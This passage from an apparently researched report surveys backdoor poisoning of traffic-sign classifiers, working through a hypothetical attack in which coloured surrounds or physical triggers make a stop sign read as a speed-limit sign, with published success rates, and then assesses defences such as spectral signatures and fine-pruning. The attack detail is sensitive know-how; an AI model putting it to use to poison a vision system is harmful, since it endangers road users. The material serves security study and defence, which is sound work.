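They also tested models on complete objects pasted onto new backgrounds. For models trained on the full ImageNet, accuracy was 6–14 percentage points lower when the background came from a random class than when it came from the object's own class. For models trained on the nine classes, it was 13–22 points lower. Both sets of images were cut-and-paste composites, so the editing does not explain the gap. For 87.5% of the objects, they found at least one background that made a model answer with the background's class.

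That last figure is for the worst background out of many, so it is weak evidence about any one colour. For an attacker who must choose a single scene, the success rate of one background across many objects is more relevant. The best insect background made a model classify up to 52% of non-insect objects as insects.

In the same study, Xiao and colleagues found evidence that the reliance on backgrounds comes from correlations in the data. A model they trained on images with randomly chosen backgrounds scored only 15% on backgrounds alone. On objects with random backgrounds, it was 17.3 points more accurate than a model trained on the original images, though it was less accurate on the originals. They also found that models with higher ImageNet accuracy were better at extracting information from backgrounds but more robust to misleading ones. A newer or more accurate network may therefore still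 learn a surround colour, even if it relies less on that colour when the object is clear.

Classifiers should rely less on background for traffic signs than for ImageNet objects such as insects. A stop sign always has the same shape and lettering and is designed to stand out, whereas insects vary greatly and often blend into their surroundings. But signs also have typical surroundings. Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, give the example of wildlife warnings on rural roads and warnings about children in towns. To isolate the effect of this correlation, they generated six artificial datasets of 82 German sign classes, three with each sign in its likely environment and three with environments assigned at random. They also spread sign-face colours across shapes and environments as evenly as they could, to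 keep the networks from relying too heavily on colour.

Sielemann and colleagues used saliency methods, which estimate how much each part of an image contributed to the classifier's answer. They concluded that a high score for the background can reflect properties of the task and the training data, although developers often treat it as a sign that the classifier has learned a false correlation. For example, a classifier may need the pixels just outside a sign to find its outline, which distinguishes an octagon from a circle. A developer who finds that a stop-sign classifier uses the background would therefore still have to change the background colour and see whether the answer changes.

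### Can anyone tell a planted colour from a natural one?

Even if changing the background colour changes the classifier's answer, the developer does not know whether an attacker planted the link. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that the developer cannot tell from the training data without further assumptions. Classical statistics can detect tampering when most of the data come from a distribution with a known form, because the tampered examples do not fit it. Nobody has a comparable description of natural images. Without one, a trigger is another feature that some images have, and it may predict a label just as cat ears predict "cat".

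They support the argument with two demonstrations on ImageNet. In the first, they pasted hats onto pictures of cats and kept the correct labels. The trained classifier was then more likely to answer "cat" when they added a hat to other images. In the second, they left the training data unchanged and found that adding a tennis ball to a picture could make a classifier answer "tennis ball", so the ball behaves like a trigger although nobody planted it. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that most kinds of planted backdoor have natural counterparts in models trained on clean data.

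Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence depends on an assumption about the attack or the data, and they describe four common ones. A turquoise surround strains most of them:

- Poisoned and clean images form separate groups in the network's internal representation. An attacker who knows that the developer relies on this can design images that do not separate.
- The trigger has a limited form, such as a small patch. A surround can fill much of the picture.
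- Poisoned images do not improve accuracy on clean ones. A correctly labelled stop sign in front of a turquoise board is still a useful training example, so it can break this assumption.
- The natural features that a classifier needs appear in more images than the attacker can alter. In the worked example, the attacker's 150 images outnumber the 50 genuine ones.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They define a feature's strength as how much the model's output changes, on images with that feature, when one more such image is added to the training set. An effective backdoor trigger must be strong at some number of poisoned images, because it has no effect on the model when there are none and controls the output when there are enough. The researchers give sky and grass as examples of weak natural features, so an unusually strong surround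 colour would stand out.

They checked the assumption in eight set-ups, training 100,000 models for each on random halves of the data. In seven, the estimated strength separated poisoned from clean images with a score of at least 97, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. In the eighth, with 5% of images wrongly labelled, the score was 60.9. Each random half already contained enough poisoned images for the backdoor to take full effect, so adding one more changed nothing. With random samples of 30% of the data, the score rose to 99.3. A developer who does not know how many images an attacker has added would have to try several sample sizes.

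*EX-RAY* (2021), which predates the argument by Khaddaj and colleagues, proposed distinguishing injected backdoors from natural features by a form of symmetry between features. The method is consistent with their argument because it adds an assumption of the kind they say is necessary.

For traffic signs, some of the missing information exists outside the images. Under the standard, a red octagon with the word STOP is a stop sign whatever stands behind it, so anyone who compares the pictures with their labels can find the 150 errors in the worked example. ImageNet has no comparable standard for cats. The argument applies more strongly to coloured boards placed behind correctly labelled signs, because the standard does not specify how often turquoise should appear behind a stop sign. In that case, the developer would need records of where and when each picture was taken, and even those might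 show only that many came from the same few streets.

The origin of the link also matters less to a developer deciding whether to release a model than to an investigator looking for a culprit. A classifier that labels a stop sign "speed limit" whenever the background is turquoise is unsafe, whether an attacker or an accident of data collection caused the fault. The developer can test for this by changing the background in pictures of stop signs, without first proving that anyone poisoned the data. The difficulty is choosing which colours to test, and in which combinations with light, distance and angle.

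## Experiments with poisoned sign images and poisoned scenes

No published experiment appears to have poisoned a stop-sign classifier with a background colour alone. The closest tests share some features of that attack. Several groups taught networks to misread signs that carry a small coloured patch. Others used triggers that alter the whole picture, including a tinted filter over the camera, and one group put billboards beside simulated traffic lights. The relevance of these tests to a background colour depends on how much of the picture the trigger fills, whether the poisoned images have wrong labels, and whether the researchers tested edited image files or photographs of real objects.

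### Coloured patches on signs

One of the earliest backdoor experiments produced the error that the stop-sign attack aims for. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a Faster R-CNN detector to read US stop signs as speed-limit signs when a small patch was on them. They imagined a customer who pays an outside firm to train a network, where the firm is dishonest and can change both the data and the training procedure. Their dataset had 8,612 images, which they sorted into three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. They pasted a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note, onto signs in the training images and changed the labels to match the intended error.

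| Trigger used in training | Clean accuracy, average | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Stop signs with the patch read as speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 88.3% | not reported |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Average clean accuracy barely changed for two of the three patches, so a customer who checked only that figure would probably have accepted the network. Accuracy on speed-limit signs fell by 4 to 12 percentage points, which a customer who checked each class might have noticed.

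A patch also makes a sign harder for an unpoisoned network to classify. Gu and colleagues measured this in a second test, counting any wrong answer as a successful attack. With the yellow square on the signs, the unpoisoned network's average accuracy fell from 90.0% to 82.0%, while the poisoned network's fell to 1.3%, so most of the poisoned network's errors came from the poisoning.

The researchers also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The poisoned network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This shows that a trigger drawn on a computer can work on a real object, but one sign is too few to estimate a success rate.

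The backdoor partly survived when Gu and colleagues adapted the poisoned US network to Swedish signs by retraining its last layers on clean images. The trigger lowered accuracy on Swedish signs from 74.9% to 61.6%, a drop of 13 points, compared with less than 3 points for a network adapted from an unpoisoned one. This effect is much weaker than that of Yao and colleagues' latent backdoor, which was designed to survive such retraining. Gu and colleagues increased the drop to 23 points by amplifying the neurons that responded to the trigger, but this also cut accuracy on Swedish signs without the trigger to 68.3%.

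Rehman and colleagues (2019), in *Backdoor Attacks in Neural Networks*, extended the evaluation of backdoors to several public autonomous-driving datasets. The choice of dataset can greatly affect the results. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FRBAT*, ran the BadNets attack on German, Belgian and Chinese signs, using four networks for each. Its average success rate was 91% on the German signs, 88% on the Chinese and 71% on the Belgian. The lowest rate for any single network was 53%.

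### Did the network learn the colour or the patch?

A network could learn to recognise a yellow square by any combination of its colour, shape, size and position. Reif, Stolz and colleagues, in *The Image Scaling Attack*, reduced this ambiguity by giving each patch a random shape, size, position and shade of yellow, so the patches had little in common beyond being small and yellow. The researchers used the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a public collection of more than 50,000 pictures in 43 classes, and labelled every patched image as a 100 km/h speed limit.

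With 5% of the training images poisoned, the network put 99.0% of the test images with a yellow patch in the speed-limit class. Its accuracy on clean images was 97.1%, the same as the unpoisoned network's. When Reif and colleagues tested the unpoisoned network on the patched images, it put 3.3% of them in that speed-limit class. This was close to the class's true share of the test images, so without poisoning, the yellow patch did not make that classification more likely.

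The researchers then put stickers on real signs. Yellow stickers produced the speed-limit answer with high confidence, and pink or green ones had no effect. This is the most direct test in the sign experiments of whether a backdoor depends on a particular colour. The researchers report that the yellow stickers worked in varied light and from different angles and distances, but do not give the number of signs or photographs.

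The yellow trigger was slightly less reliable on the German priority-road sign, probably because the sign is also yellow and the patch did not stand out. A surround could have a similar problem if its colour were close to the octagon's red. Turquoise would contrast strongly with red, but Reif and colleagues tested only patches on the sign.

Reif and colleagues also tested an attack that kept the labels correct, placing a green rectangle only on images of the target class. With the rectangle on 30% of that class, or about 1% of all training images, the attack succeeded on 93.5% of test images. The success rate fell to 79.3% with the rectangle on 10% of the class and to 22.9% with it on 5%. These results are much stronger than those Khaddaj and colleagues obtained on CIFAR-10 with correct labels and undistorted images. The reason is unclear because the two studies used different images, triggers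 and networks, but Reif and colleagues kept the rectangle's size, shade and position fixed, which should make it easier to learn. Real green stickers worked only when their shade and position were close to those in training, and a roadside attacker could not control a surround that precisely.

In both attacks, Reif and colleagues hid the patch so that it appeared only when the software shrank the image for the network. An annotator looking at the full-size image would see nothing odd. Hiding the patch this way requires editing the image file, which a roadside attacker cannot do.

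### Tints, overlays and a striped wall

A trigger that covers the whole image is closer in area to a surround, but it also changes the sign. *Color Backdoor* (2023) used a shift in colour space as a digital trigger. Some of the same researchers later tested a physical version, in which a coloured filter over the car's camera tints everything it records. In *Stealthy Physical Backdoor Attacks against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) assumed that the attacker sells or gives away mislabelled poisoned data and has no control over training. They poisoned 5% of the images in a German and a Chinese dataset and trained two networks on each.

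On edited image files, the tint succeeded 96.5–98.8% of the time, and clean accuracy fell by about one percentage point. With real filters in three colours, the success rate was 90.5–96.2%. These results show that networks can learn a colour change with no shape or edges of its own, and are some of the best evidence for the surround attack. They do not show whether the networks relied on the tinted background or the tinted sign. The attacker must also reach the car to fit the filter.

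When the poisoned data contained only the intended tint, random tints also triggered the backdoor in 76% of the Chinese images and 82% of the German ones. Such a backdoor would be hard to hide, because a sunset or different camera colour settings might reveal it. Jiang and colleagues had to add an equal number of images with random tints and correct labels before the network responded almost exclusively to the intended tint.

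The extra images might be unnecessary if the trigger is the colour around the sign. Ordinary training data already include correctly labelled stop signs in front of brick, foliage and sky, which should teach the network that other backgrounds do not change the label. A background close to turquoise, such as a pale blue wall, could still set off the backdoor if the clean data contained few signs against similar colours.

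*A New Backdoor Attack in CNNs by Training Set Corruption* (Barni, Kallas and Tondi, 2019) tested something closer to a background trigger on images of handwritten digits. The researchers added a faint brightening that grew from one side of the image to the other. It was visible mainly in the background, which is almost uniformly dark in these images. They altered only images of one target digit and left every label correct. Altering 20% of those images made the network classify 23–77% of the other digits as the target, depending on the target chosen. Altering 40% raised the range to 69–91%.

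The same brightening worked poorly on traffic signs, because networks could hardly detect it among the detail of a real street scene. Barni and colleagues switched to a sinusoidal overlay, a pattern of faint light and dark bands across the picture. They used 16 classes of German signs, with about 1,000 training images each, and altered 20% of one class. Success rates ranged from 26% to 93%, depending on the target sign and on how strong the bands were in the test images. Each figure is an average over only the seven classes that were easiest to fool, so the rate over all classes would be lower. Altering more training images did not make the attack much more successful.

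Wu and colleagues report 87–100% for the same kind of overlay. They used larger, more modern networks, and the two studies also differ in their datasets and possibly in how they applied the attack. The overlay can work on signs, but how reliably is uncertain. It also changes brightness equally in red, green and blue, so it is not a colour trigger. A turquoise wall would be much more conspicuous than either of these overlays, which should help the network learn it. However, the failure of the gradual brightening suggests that a background trigger for digits may not work in street scenes.

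*How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, used a striped wall behind the object as a trigger. In federated learning, many participants train a shared model on their own data and send only their changes to the model. *Color Matters* (Herath, Zhao and Bagchi, 2026) explains that Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted backdoors by replacing the shared model while preserving its ordinary performance. The striped wall is evidence that a network can connect scenery with a wrong answer. However, stripes are a pattern as well as a set of colours, and a participant who can send altered model parameters has more power than someone who can only supply images.

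### Matching the trigger colour to the target

Herath and colleagues compared trigger colours directly, but on faces instead of road signs. Their network sorted portraits from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs, by hair colour. Two of the ten participants in federated training were malicious. They used an image-editing model to add a mask or sunglasses to some of their pictures, and labelled black hair as blond or blond hair as black. The researchers changed only the accessory's colour, keeping the type of accessory and the number of poisoned images the same.

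| Accessory and intended error | White accessory | Black accessory |
|---|---|---|
| Mask, black hair read as blond | 91.7% | 84.7% |
| Mask, blond hair read as black | 91.3% | 99.9% |
| Sunglasses, black hair read as blond | 94.1% | 87.9% |
| Sunglasses, blond hair read as black | 93.0% | 96.6% |

The white mask worked better when the target was blond, and the black mask worked better when the target was black. The same was true in all four comparisons that used a stronger attack against a server with a defence. The gains across the eight comparisons ranged from 2.8 to 14.3 percentage points. The largest gain is the least certain, because the black mask's success rate in that comparison averaged 71.8% with a standard deviation of 35.5 points.

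If the pattern held for traffic signs, a white surround would help an attacker get a US stop sign classified as a speed-limit sign, since speed-limit signs have white faces. But white walls and bright skies are common behind stop signs, so a rarer colour could easily work better even if it resembled the target less. Hair colour may also be a special case, because colour defines the classes, whereas a speed-limit sign also has numerals and a rectangular shape.

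### Billboards beside simulated traffic lights

The Bait and Switch experiment by Patel and colleagues is the closest to poisoning by altering a street, because the researchers changed neither the image files nor the labels. In the CARLA simulator, a classifier first learned to recognize red, yellow and green lights in one town, where its accuracy was 99.6%. Its accuracy was only 65.5% in a second town, which gave the developer a reason to retrain it there.

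The second town had 37 traffic lights. During retraining, a billboard beside some of them showed a dog when the light was green, a cat when it was red and a fish when it was yellow. For the attack, the billboards instead showed a cat at green, a fish at red and a dog at yellow.

| Lights with billboards during retraining | Accuracy, test billboards at the same lights | Accuracy, test billboards at different lights |
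|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.25% | not applicable |
| 3 | 77% | 85% |
| 5 | 69% | 75% |
| 9 | 64% | 73% |
| 18 | 62% | 63% |
| 37 | 33.89% | not applicable |

The first row is a control, for which Patel and colleagues retrained a classifier on clean data from the second town and tested it with billboards beside the lights. It was 98.25% accurate, so the billboards did not confuse a classifier that had never learned to use them. The right-hand column shows that the false association also affected lights that had no billboard during retraining. Moving the billboards by a few metres made little difference, and other pictures worked about as well as the animals.

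With all 37 lights poisoned, accuracy was 33.89%, close to what random guessing among three states would give. This does not show that the classifier ignored the lights, because every billboard in the test matched a wrong state, and a classifier that used only the billboards would have scored zero. Accuracy fell sharply between 18 and 37 poisoned lights, probably because a classifier trained with billboards at only some lights still had to learn to read the lamps at the others.

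The attack was weaker when Patel and colleagues retrained less of the network. With billboards at 18 lights, accuracy fell to 62.4% when they retrained all the layers, but only to 73.7% when they retrained the last few, which held 21% of the parameters. However, retraining more layers helps remove a latent backdoor from a pretrained model, so a developer cannot protect against both attacks just by choosing how many layers to retrain.

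Three of 37 lights is 8%, which would be about 80 lights in a city with 1,000. Each would need an electronic billboard that changes in time with the signal. A stop sign never changes, so the attacker would need only a painted board, but the sign would be a harder target because its shape and lettering already identify it. The states of a traffic light differ mainly in the colour and position of one small lamp, which is harder to recognise than a large billboard next to it.

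The simulation may also have made the attack look stronger than it would be on real streets. The retraining set had about 37,000 images of only 37 lights, and the test images came from the same town. A classifier trained on thousands of different junctions would rely less on the billboards unless the attacker poisoned many of those junctions. Patel and colleagues also reported accuracy over all three states together, which does not show how often the classifier read red as green, the most dangerous error.

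### Fluorescent ink and chipped paint

Physical triggers must stay recognisable as light, distance and angle change. Since 2025, researchers have also tried to make them less conspicuous than a Post-it note. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (*FIGhost*, 2025) and Wu and colleagues used fluorescent ink, which is transparent in normal light and glows under an ultraviolet lamp. An attacker could mark a sign in advance and switch the trigger on only when a chosen car approaches. The trigger in Jiang and colleagues' work was paint missing from the edges of the sign, which looks like ordinary wear.

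| Study | Trigger | Test conditions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Chipped paint | 1,000 photographs of 10 signs | 91.5–93.5% |
| Yuan and colleagues | Red fluorescent ink | 104 photographs at 5 metres | 94.2–100% |
| Wu and colleagues | Green fluorescent ink | Daytime, 1–2 metres | 90–100% |
| Wu and colleagues | Green fluorescent ink | Night, 1–3 metres | 90–100% |
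| Wu and colleagues | Green fluorescent ink | Night, 4 metres | 50–100% |

Yuan and colleagues assumed an attacker who fully controls training and publishes the finished model for others to download. Jiang and Wu and their colleagues assumed an attacker who can only supply poisoned data with wrong labels.

Yuan and colleagues tested the widest range of software, with two detectors and two vision-language models, which answer questions about a picture. They trained the models to overlook a marked sign, to see a stop sign on a marked blank board, or to read another marked sign as a stop sign. The first error could make a car drive past a stop sign, while the other two would make it stop needlessly.

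Yuan and colleagues used a red heart as the trigger because it resembled common graffiti. The heart also happened to match the red of the target class, stop signs, which may have raised the success rate if the pattern Herath and colleagues found applies to signs. Yuan and colleagues reported success rates only for poisoned models, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the poisoning.

Both studies found that bright light makes the ink less effective. Yuan and colleagues took their main photographs at 1,000 lux (lux measures how much light falls on a surface). At 3,000 lux the success rates were 84–90%. They also report 91–96% in sunny weather, which is hard to reconcile with the 3,000-lux result because direct sunlight is tens of thousands of lux. The sign may have been in shade. Wu and colleagues give no daytime result at 3 or 4 metres because the glowing pattern was no longer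 clearly visible. All their outdoor figures are multiples of 10%, which suggests they made few attempts at each distance and angle.

The chipped-paint trigger does not depend on a lamp, but like the tinted filter, it can be set off by accident. When Jiang and colleagues trained without extra, correctly labelled examples, random chips set off the backdoor in 81% of the Chinese images and 88% of the German ones. The developer would then have noticed the fault when testing old signs with worn edges. With the extra examples, random chips almost never set off the backdoor.

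These triggers show that a backdoor can respond to a change that passers-by would miss or ignore. But the attacker must prepare every sign, and fluorescent ink also requires a person or a remotely controlled lamp near the sign when the car arrives. None of the physical tests used a surround colour already found at many junctions.

### Crops, frames and the size of the training set

Many of these tests used pictures already cropped to a single sign, and the width of the crop is critical for a surround colour. Reif and colleagues ran a detector on full photographs of real signs and extended its box by 10% on every side before passing the contents to the classifier. If the original box fitted a stop sign exactly, the surround would fill about 42% of the larger crop, compared with 17% of the original box. They also trained on copies shrunk to 0.8 times the original size and padded with the average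 colour of the picture's border, which would spread a surround colour over still more of the image. Two developers who prepare the same poisoned data differently could therefore end up with very different faults.

Most of the physical results measure success on individual photographs, whereas a car's camera records many frames as it approaches a sign. Yuan and colleagues found that success fell sharply beyond 20 metres, because the sign became too small in the image. They argue that this matters little, since a car responds to a sign only once it is close enough to recognise it. Whether the limit matters depends on the car's speed. At 50 km/h, a car braking gently at 3 metres per second squared needs about 32 metres to stop. If its software can read an unlit stop sign from further away than that, the car will already be slowing down when the trigger starts to work, and tracking may preserve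 the earlier, correct reading. A surround colour might be visible from further away than a mark on the sign, though not necessarily for the whole approach.

The training sets were also small by industrial standards, and the share of images an attacker must poison may not scale simply with dataset size. Abad and colleagues found that the attack generally succeeds more often as the poisoning rate rises, but accuracy on clean images eventually falls. When Wu and colleagues poisoned 1% of the images, their fluorescent trigger succeeded on 91% of German signs, 73% of Chinese signs and 9% of Belgian signs. At 5%, it succeeded on more than 94% in all three datasets. They attribute the difference to dataset size, since 1% of the large German set is many more images than 1% of the small Belgian one.

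If the number of poisoned images matters more than the percentage, a manufacturer with millions of pictures might be vulnerable to a much lower rate than 5%. But a larger collection would also contain more correctly labelled stop signs in front of the trigger colour. Most of the experiments avoided such conflicting examples by using triggers that seldom or never appear in clean data. In a preliminary test on handwritten digits, for example, Gu and colleagues checked that the corner where they would put the trigger was dark in every clean image. These experiments therefore do not show how many poisoned images an attacker would need if the trigger were a colour that already appears behind some signs.

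None of these researchers had access to a manufacturer's training process. They chose the training images themselves, and in the wrong-label attacks nobody checked the labels before training. A manufacturer might discard many of the poisoned images as duplicates or correct their labels. It might also train for longer, use more varied images, or start from a network that already reads signs well. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested an AI component, not a complete vehicle. The experiments show that sign-reading networks can learn coloured triggers under favourable conditions, but their success rates do not estimate how often a production car would miss a stop sign.

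## Tests of defences against poisoned training data

A developer can check the data before training, alter the images during training, or examine the finished network. In *SoK: The Last Line of Defense*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 backdoor defences from leading security and AI conferences. Nearly 60% work on a trained model, about a third act during training, and few screen the data beforehand. Screening may still be the most useful step against a colour trigger, because anyone who looks for the link between colour and label can find it in the data.

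### Checks before training

Cinà and colleagues recommend ordinary security measures for training data, though these recommendations are not based on tests. Only trusted staff should be able to modify or validate the data, and the developer should log who handled which files. The logs mainly help once someone has noticed a fault. They also suggest randomising when and where different suppliers collect data, which would hinder someone who puts coloured boards along a known collection route.

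A label audit, in which a second person checks a sample of the labels, works better if the developer first sorts the images by surround colour. In the turquoise example, the attacker labels 150 stop signs "speed limit". Suppose the "speed limit" class also has 10,000 genuine images, 50 of them with turquoise surrounds. A random sample of 100 images from the class has a 77% chance of containing at least one of the attacker's, but one or two wrong labels would look like ordinary mistakes. A count by surround colour would show that turquoise makes up 2% of this class and perhaps 0.5% of the others. An auditor who then opened ten of the turquoise images would find seven or eight stop signs.

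The count is less useful for detecting an attack if the attacker photographs 150 real speed-limit signs in front of turquoise boards. The data contains the same excess of speed-limit signs with turquoise surrounds, but every label is correct, and the developer cannot tell from the images alone whether an attacker staged them or they came from a town with turquoise walls. The developer can still weaken the link between turquoise and speed-limit signs by removing the excess images or adding images of stop signs with turquoise surrounds.

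A count also depends on software that separates each sign from its surround and groups the surrounds by colour. Shade and evening light could cause the software to put photos of the same painted board in different colour groups. Published tests of such counts on sign data are hard to find, so their error rate is unknown.

### Altering the images during training

Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the images. Colour jitter, a common form, randomly shifts hue and brightness. It should weaken a colour trigger, because the attacker's turquoise becomes green in one copy and violet in another. But jitter normally shifts the whole image at once, so red and turquoise, which are nearly opposite on the colour wheel, stay nearly opposite. A network could therefore learn the contrast between the sign and its surround instead of the colour. Strong jitter also removes information the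 classifier needs, since colour helps to distinguish real signs.

The best figures for augmentation on traffic signs come from a different attack. In *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles*, Hapuarachchi, Dang and Xiong (2025) added a faint pattern to every training image, with a different pattern for each class of sign. These "error-minimising" patterns make the training loss easy to reduce, so the network learns the patterns instead of the signs. On clean test images, accuracy fell from 99.90% to 10.6% for German signs and from 98.56% to 25.18% for Chinese ones. The attack is not a backdoor, because it has no trigger. It degrades the whole classifier, so an ordinary accuracy test would expose it.

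Hapuarachchi and colleagues then trained on greyscale, colour-jittered and colour-inverted copies. Accuracy recovered to 96.05% on the German signs and 98.08% on the Chinese signs. Against fainter patterns, greyscale alone restored accuracy on the German signs to above 99%. Adversarial training, which trains the network on deliberately perturbed images and needs more computation, reached 91.52% accuracy on the German signs with the strongest patterns.

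The recovery is mildly encouraging, because a turquoise surround also predicts the label without being part of the sign. However, the patterns changed each colour value by at most 16 steps out of 255, so converting the picture to grey could easily disrupt them. A turquoise wall is a much larger change, and it can still differ in brightness from other surrounds in a grey picture. The error-minimising attack was also unusually fragile. Accuracy stayed above 90% when just 5% of the training images were left clean, whereas a backdoor normally requires poisoning only a small share of the data.

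The procedure would also give a developer little warning of a backdoor, because it adds transformations only until accuracy on clean images reaches a target. A backdoored classifier would probably reach that target after the first transformation. Hapuarachchi and colleagues built a separate detector that recognised poisoned images more than 99% of the time, but they trained it on examples of the same attack, which a developer facing an unknown trigger would not have.

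Replacing the background is a more direct defence against a surround colour. Xiao and colleagues found that classifiers trained on random backgrounds relied less on the background, although they did not test a backdoor. If the developer cuts out every sign and pastes it onto a random scene, the 150 mislabelled stop signs no longer share a surround colour. The network then cannot use that colour to separate them from the 10,000 correctly labelled ones, so it should classify both groups as stop signs.

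If the developer keeps the originals and adds one pasted copy of each, some of the new scenes should contain the trigger colour. If 5% of them are turquoise, the training set has about 550 correctly labelled stop signs on turquoise and 158 mislabelled ones, so the share of wrong labels in that group falls from 75% to 22%. This assumes that the network treats original and pasted images alike. If it can distinguish the pasted ones by their cut edges, it could learn a separate rule for the originals, and the backdoor would survive. Background replacement also doesn't remove a trigger colour on the sign face, because it leaves the sign intact.

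Some kinds of data augmentation can make poisoning more effective. In *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks over Augmented 3D Point Cloud*, Lazrag, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to separate two classes of computer-modelled object. They poisoned up to 40% of the training objects in one class by removing half of each object's points at random. They measured the attack success rate as the number of additional objects of that class that the classifier missed, divided by all 600 test objects. With 40% poisoned, the rate was 5.8%. It rose to 17.6% when they trained a generative network on the poisoned objects and then trained the classifier on the network's synthetic objects instead. Only half the test objects belonged to the targeted class, so 17.6% corresponds to about 35% of that class.

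This finding applies only partly to sign images. A generative network learns from the poisoned objects and can reproduce their defects, whereas colour jitter applies a fixed rule. The objects also had no colour, and the poison made the classifier worse in general without installing a trigger. The parallel would be closer if a developer trained an image generator on the poisoned sign collection and used it to produce more speed-limit signs. Some of the new images would probably show stop signs on a turquoise background.

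### Finding poisoned images with the trained network

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, use the poisoned network to identify the images that poisoned it. Before a network chooses a class, it converts the image into a long list of numbers, called a representation. A trigger helps the network predict the attacker's label, so training tends to amplify the trigger in the representation. Poisoned images then lie away from clean images with the same label. The method has six steps:

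1. Train the network on all the data, including any poison.
2. For every image x_i with a given label, record the representation R(x_i) from one of the later layers.
3. Compute the average representation R̄ for that label and subtract it from each R(x_i).
4. Find the direction v along which the results vary most.
5. Give each image the score ((R(x_i) − R̄) · v)², which is large if the image lies far from the average in that direction.
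6. Remove the highest-scoring images, repeat for every label, and retrain from scratch.

The developer has to guess the largest number of images that the attacker could have added, and removes 1.5 times as many.

The method relies on variation because a small, distant group stretches the whole set of representations towards itself. If the group is far enough away, the direction of greatest variation points roughly from the clean images to the poisoned ones. Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate the two groups well when

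‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

Here μ_D and μ_W are the average representations of the clean and poisoned images, ε is the share of the label's images that are poisoned, and σ² is an upper limit on each group's variance in any direction. If ε is 10%, the condition requires the averages to be about 8σ apart. With 150 poisoned images among 10,150, ε is about 1.5% and the required distance rises to about 20σ. The method may work at shorter distances, since the proof gives only a sufficient condition and Tran and colleagues did not try to find the smallest constant.

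They tested the method on CIFAR-10, using poisoned images with small coloured marks and wrong labels. In one case, the poisoned network gave the attacker's answer for 99.3% of marked images. After they removed the suspect images and retrained the network, this fell to 1.1%, close to the 1.0% for a network trained on clean data. In the least successful of their main tests, the method missed 57 of 250 poisoned images, but the attack's success rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%. Scoring the raw pixels did not work.

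The method should have a good chance of catching stop signs with turquoise surrounds that are labelled as speed-limit signs, because they differ from the rest of their class in both shape and surround. Real speed-limit signs in front of turquoise boards differ only in the surround, so ordinary variation, such as the difference between day and night, could dominate the direction v. The developer would then discard night photographs instead.

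Activation clustering also examines activity inside the network to find poisoned images. It groups images that share a label by the neurons they activate. Kolouri, Saha and colleagues explain in *Universal Litmus Patterns* that a clean speed-limit sign activates features of speed-limit signs, while a mislabelled stop sign activates features of stop signs and of the trigger. If the poisoned images are correctly labelled, they also activate features of speed-limit signs, so the clean and poisoned images may not separate. Both methods also need the poisoned training set, which a developer who downloads a finished model usually does not have.

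A trigger's colour does not necessarily make poisoned images harder to detect. *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling* (2019) reports that its defence cut attack success to about 2% for triggers in random colours and about 4% for black-and-white ones. It argues that attackers usually choose triggers unlike anything in the clean data, so poisoned images form their own cluster. That argument is weaker when the trigger is a surround colour that already appears behind genuine signs.

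### Finding or removing the backdoor itself

Neural Cleanse needs the network and some clean images, but not the poisoned data. It searches for the smallest change that makes the network assign images of one class to another. If a tiny patch makes the network classify nearly every stop sign as a speed-limit sign, the network may contain a backdoor. Kolouri and colleagues point out that the search may have to cover every pair of classes, which means 1,806 pairs for 43 classes of German signs. The method also needs a strong assumption about the trigger's form to distinguish a backdoor from a harmless weakness.

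A surround colour can fill more than 40% of a loosely cropped image of a stop sign, while a smaller change to the lettering might be enough to make a clean network classify the sign as a speed limit. The search for a backdoor could still succeed if a few turquoise pixels near the edge are enough to trigger it, which depends on what the network learned.

Kolouri and colleagues developed a faster screening method. They trained hundreds of clean and poisoned networks, then computed a few test images that the two kinds respond to differently. On German traffic signs, the method ranked a poisoned network as more suspicious than a clean one about 96% of the time. The test used new triggers, but they were patches of 5 by 5 pixels, like those used to develop the method. The result therefore does not show whether the method would detect a scene-wide colour used as a trigger.

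Fine-pruning is meant to remove a backdoor without identifying the trigger. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) run clean images through the network, record how active each neuron in a late layer is, and delete the least active neurons first. This tends to remove neurons that respond only to the trigger, because they are inactive on clean images. Liu et al. stop pruning when accuracy on clean images falls too far, then briefly retrain the remaining network on clean images.

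They tested it on a version of the BadNets sticky-note attack that counts any wrong sign class as a success. The poisoned network had 85% accuracy on clean images and a 99.2% attack success rate. The table also covers an attacker who anticipates the defence and trains the network to use the same neurons for clean and triggered images.

| Defence | Clean accuracy, ordinary attack | Attack success, ordinary attack | Clean accuracy, pruning-aware attack | Attack success, pruning-aware attack |
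|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 99.1% | 82.0% | 89.9% |
| Retraining only | 85.7% | 92.1% | 87.2% | 41.9% |
| Fine-pruning | 87.3% | 28.8% | 87.4% | 36.6% |

Liu and colleagues define attack success here as the proportional loss of accuracy when the note is on the sign. By that measure, the unpoisoned BadNets network would score about 9%, because a yellow square makes signs harder to read even without a backdoor. Part of the remaining 28.8% may therefore be unrelated to the backdoor, but the defence did not fully remove the backdoor.

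Pruning is less promising against turquoise. Clean images already contain some turquoise and plenty of blue sky and green foliage, so the neurons that respond to the colour may not be dormant. Retraining could help more if the trusted images include enough stop signs with turquoise surrounds. But if the developer takes those images from the poisoned collection, retraining could reinforce the fault. The pruning-aware attack is less of a concern for a company that trains its own network, because the attacker must control training, not just supply images.

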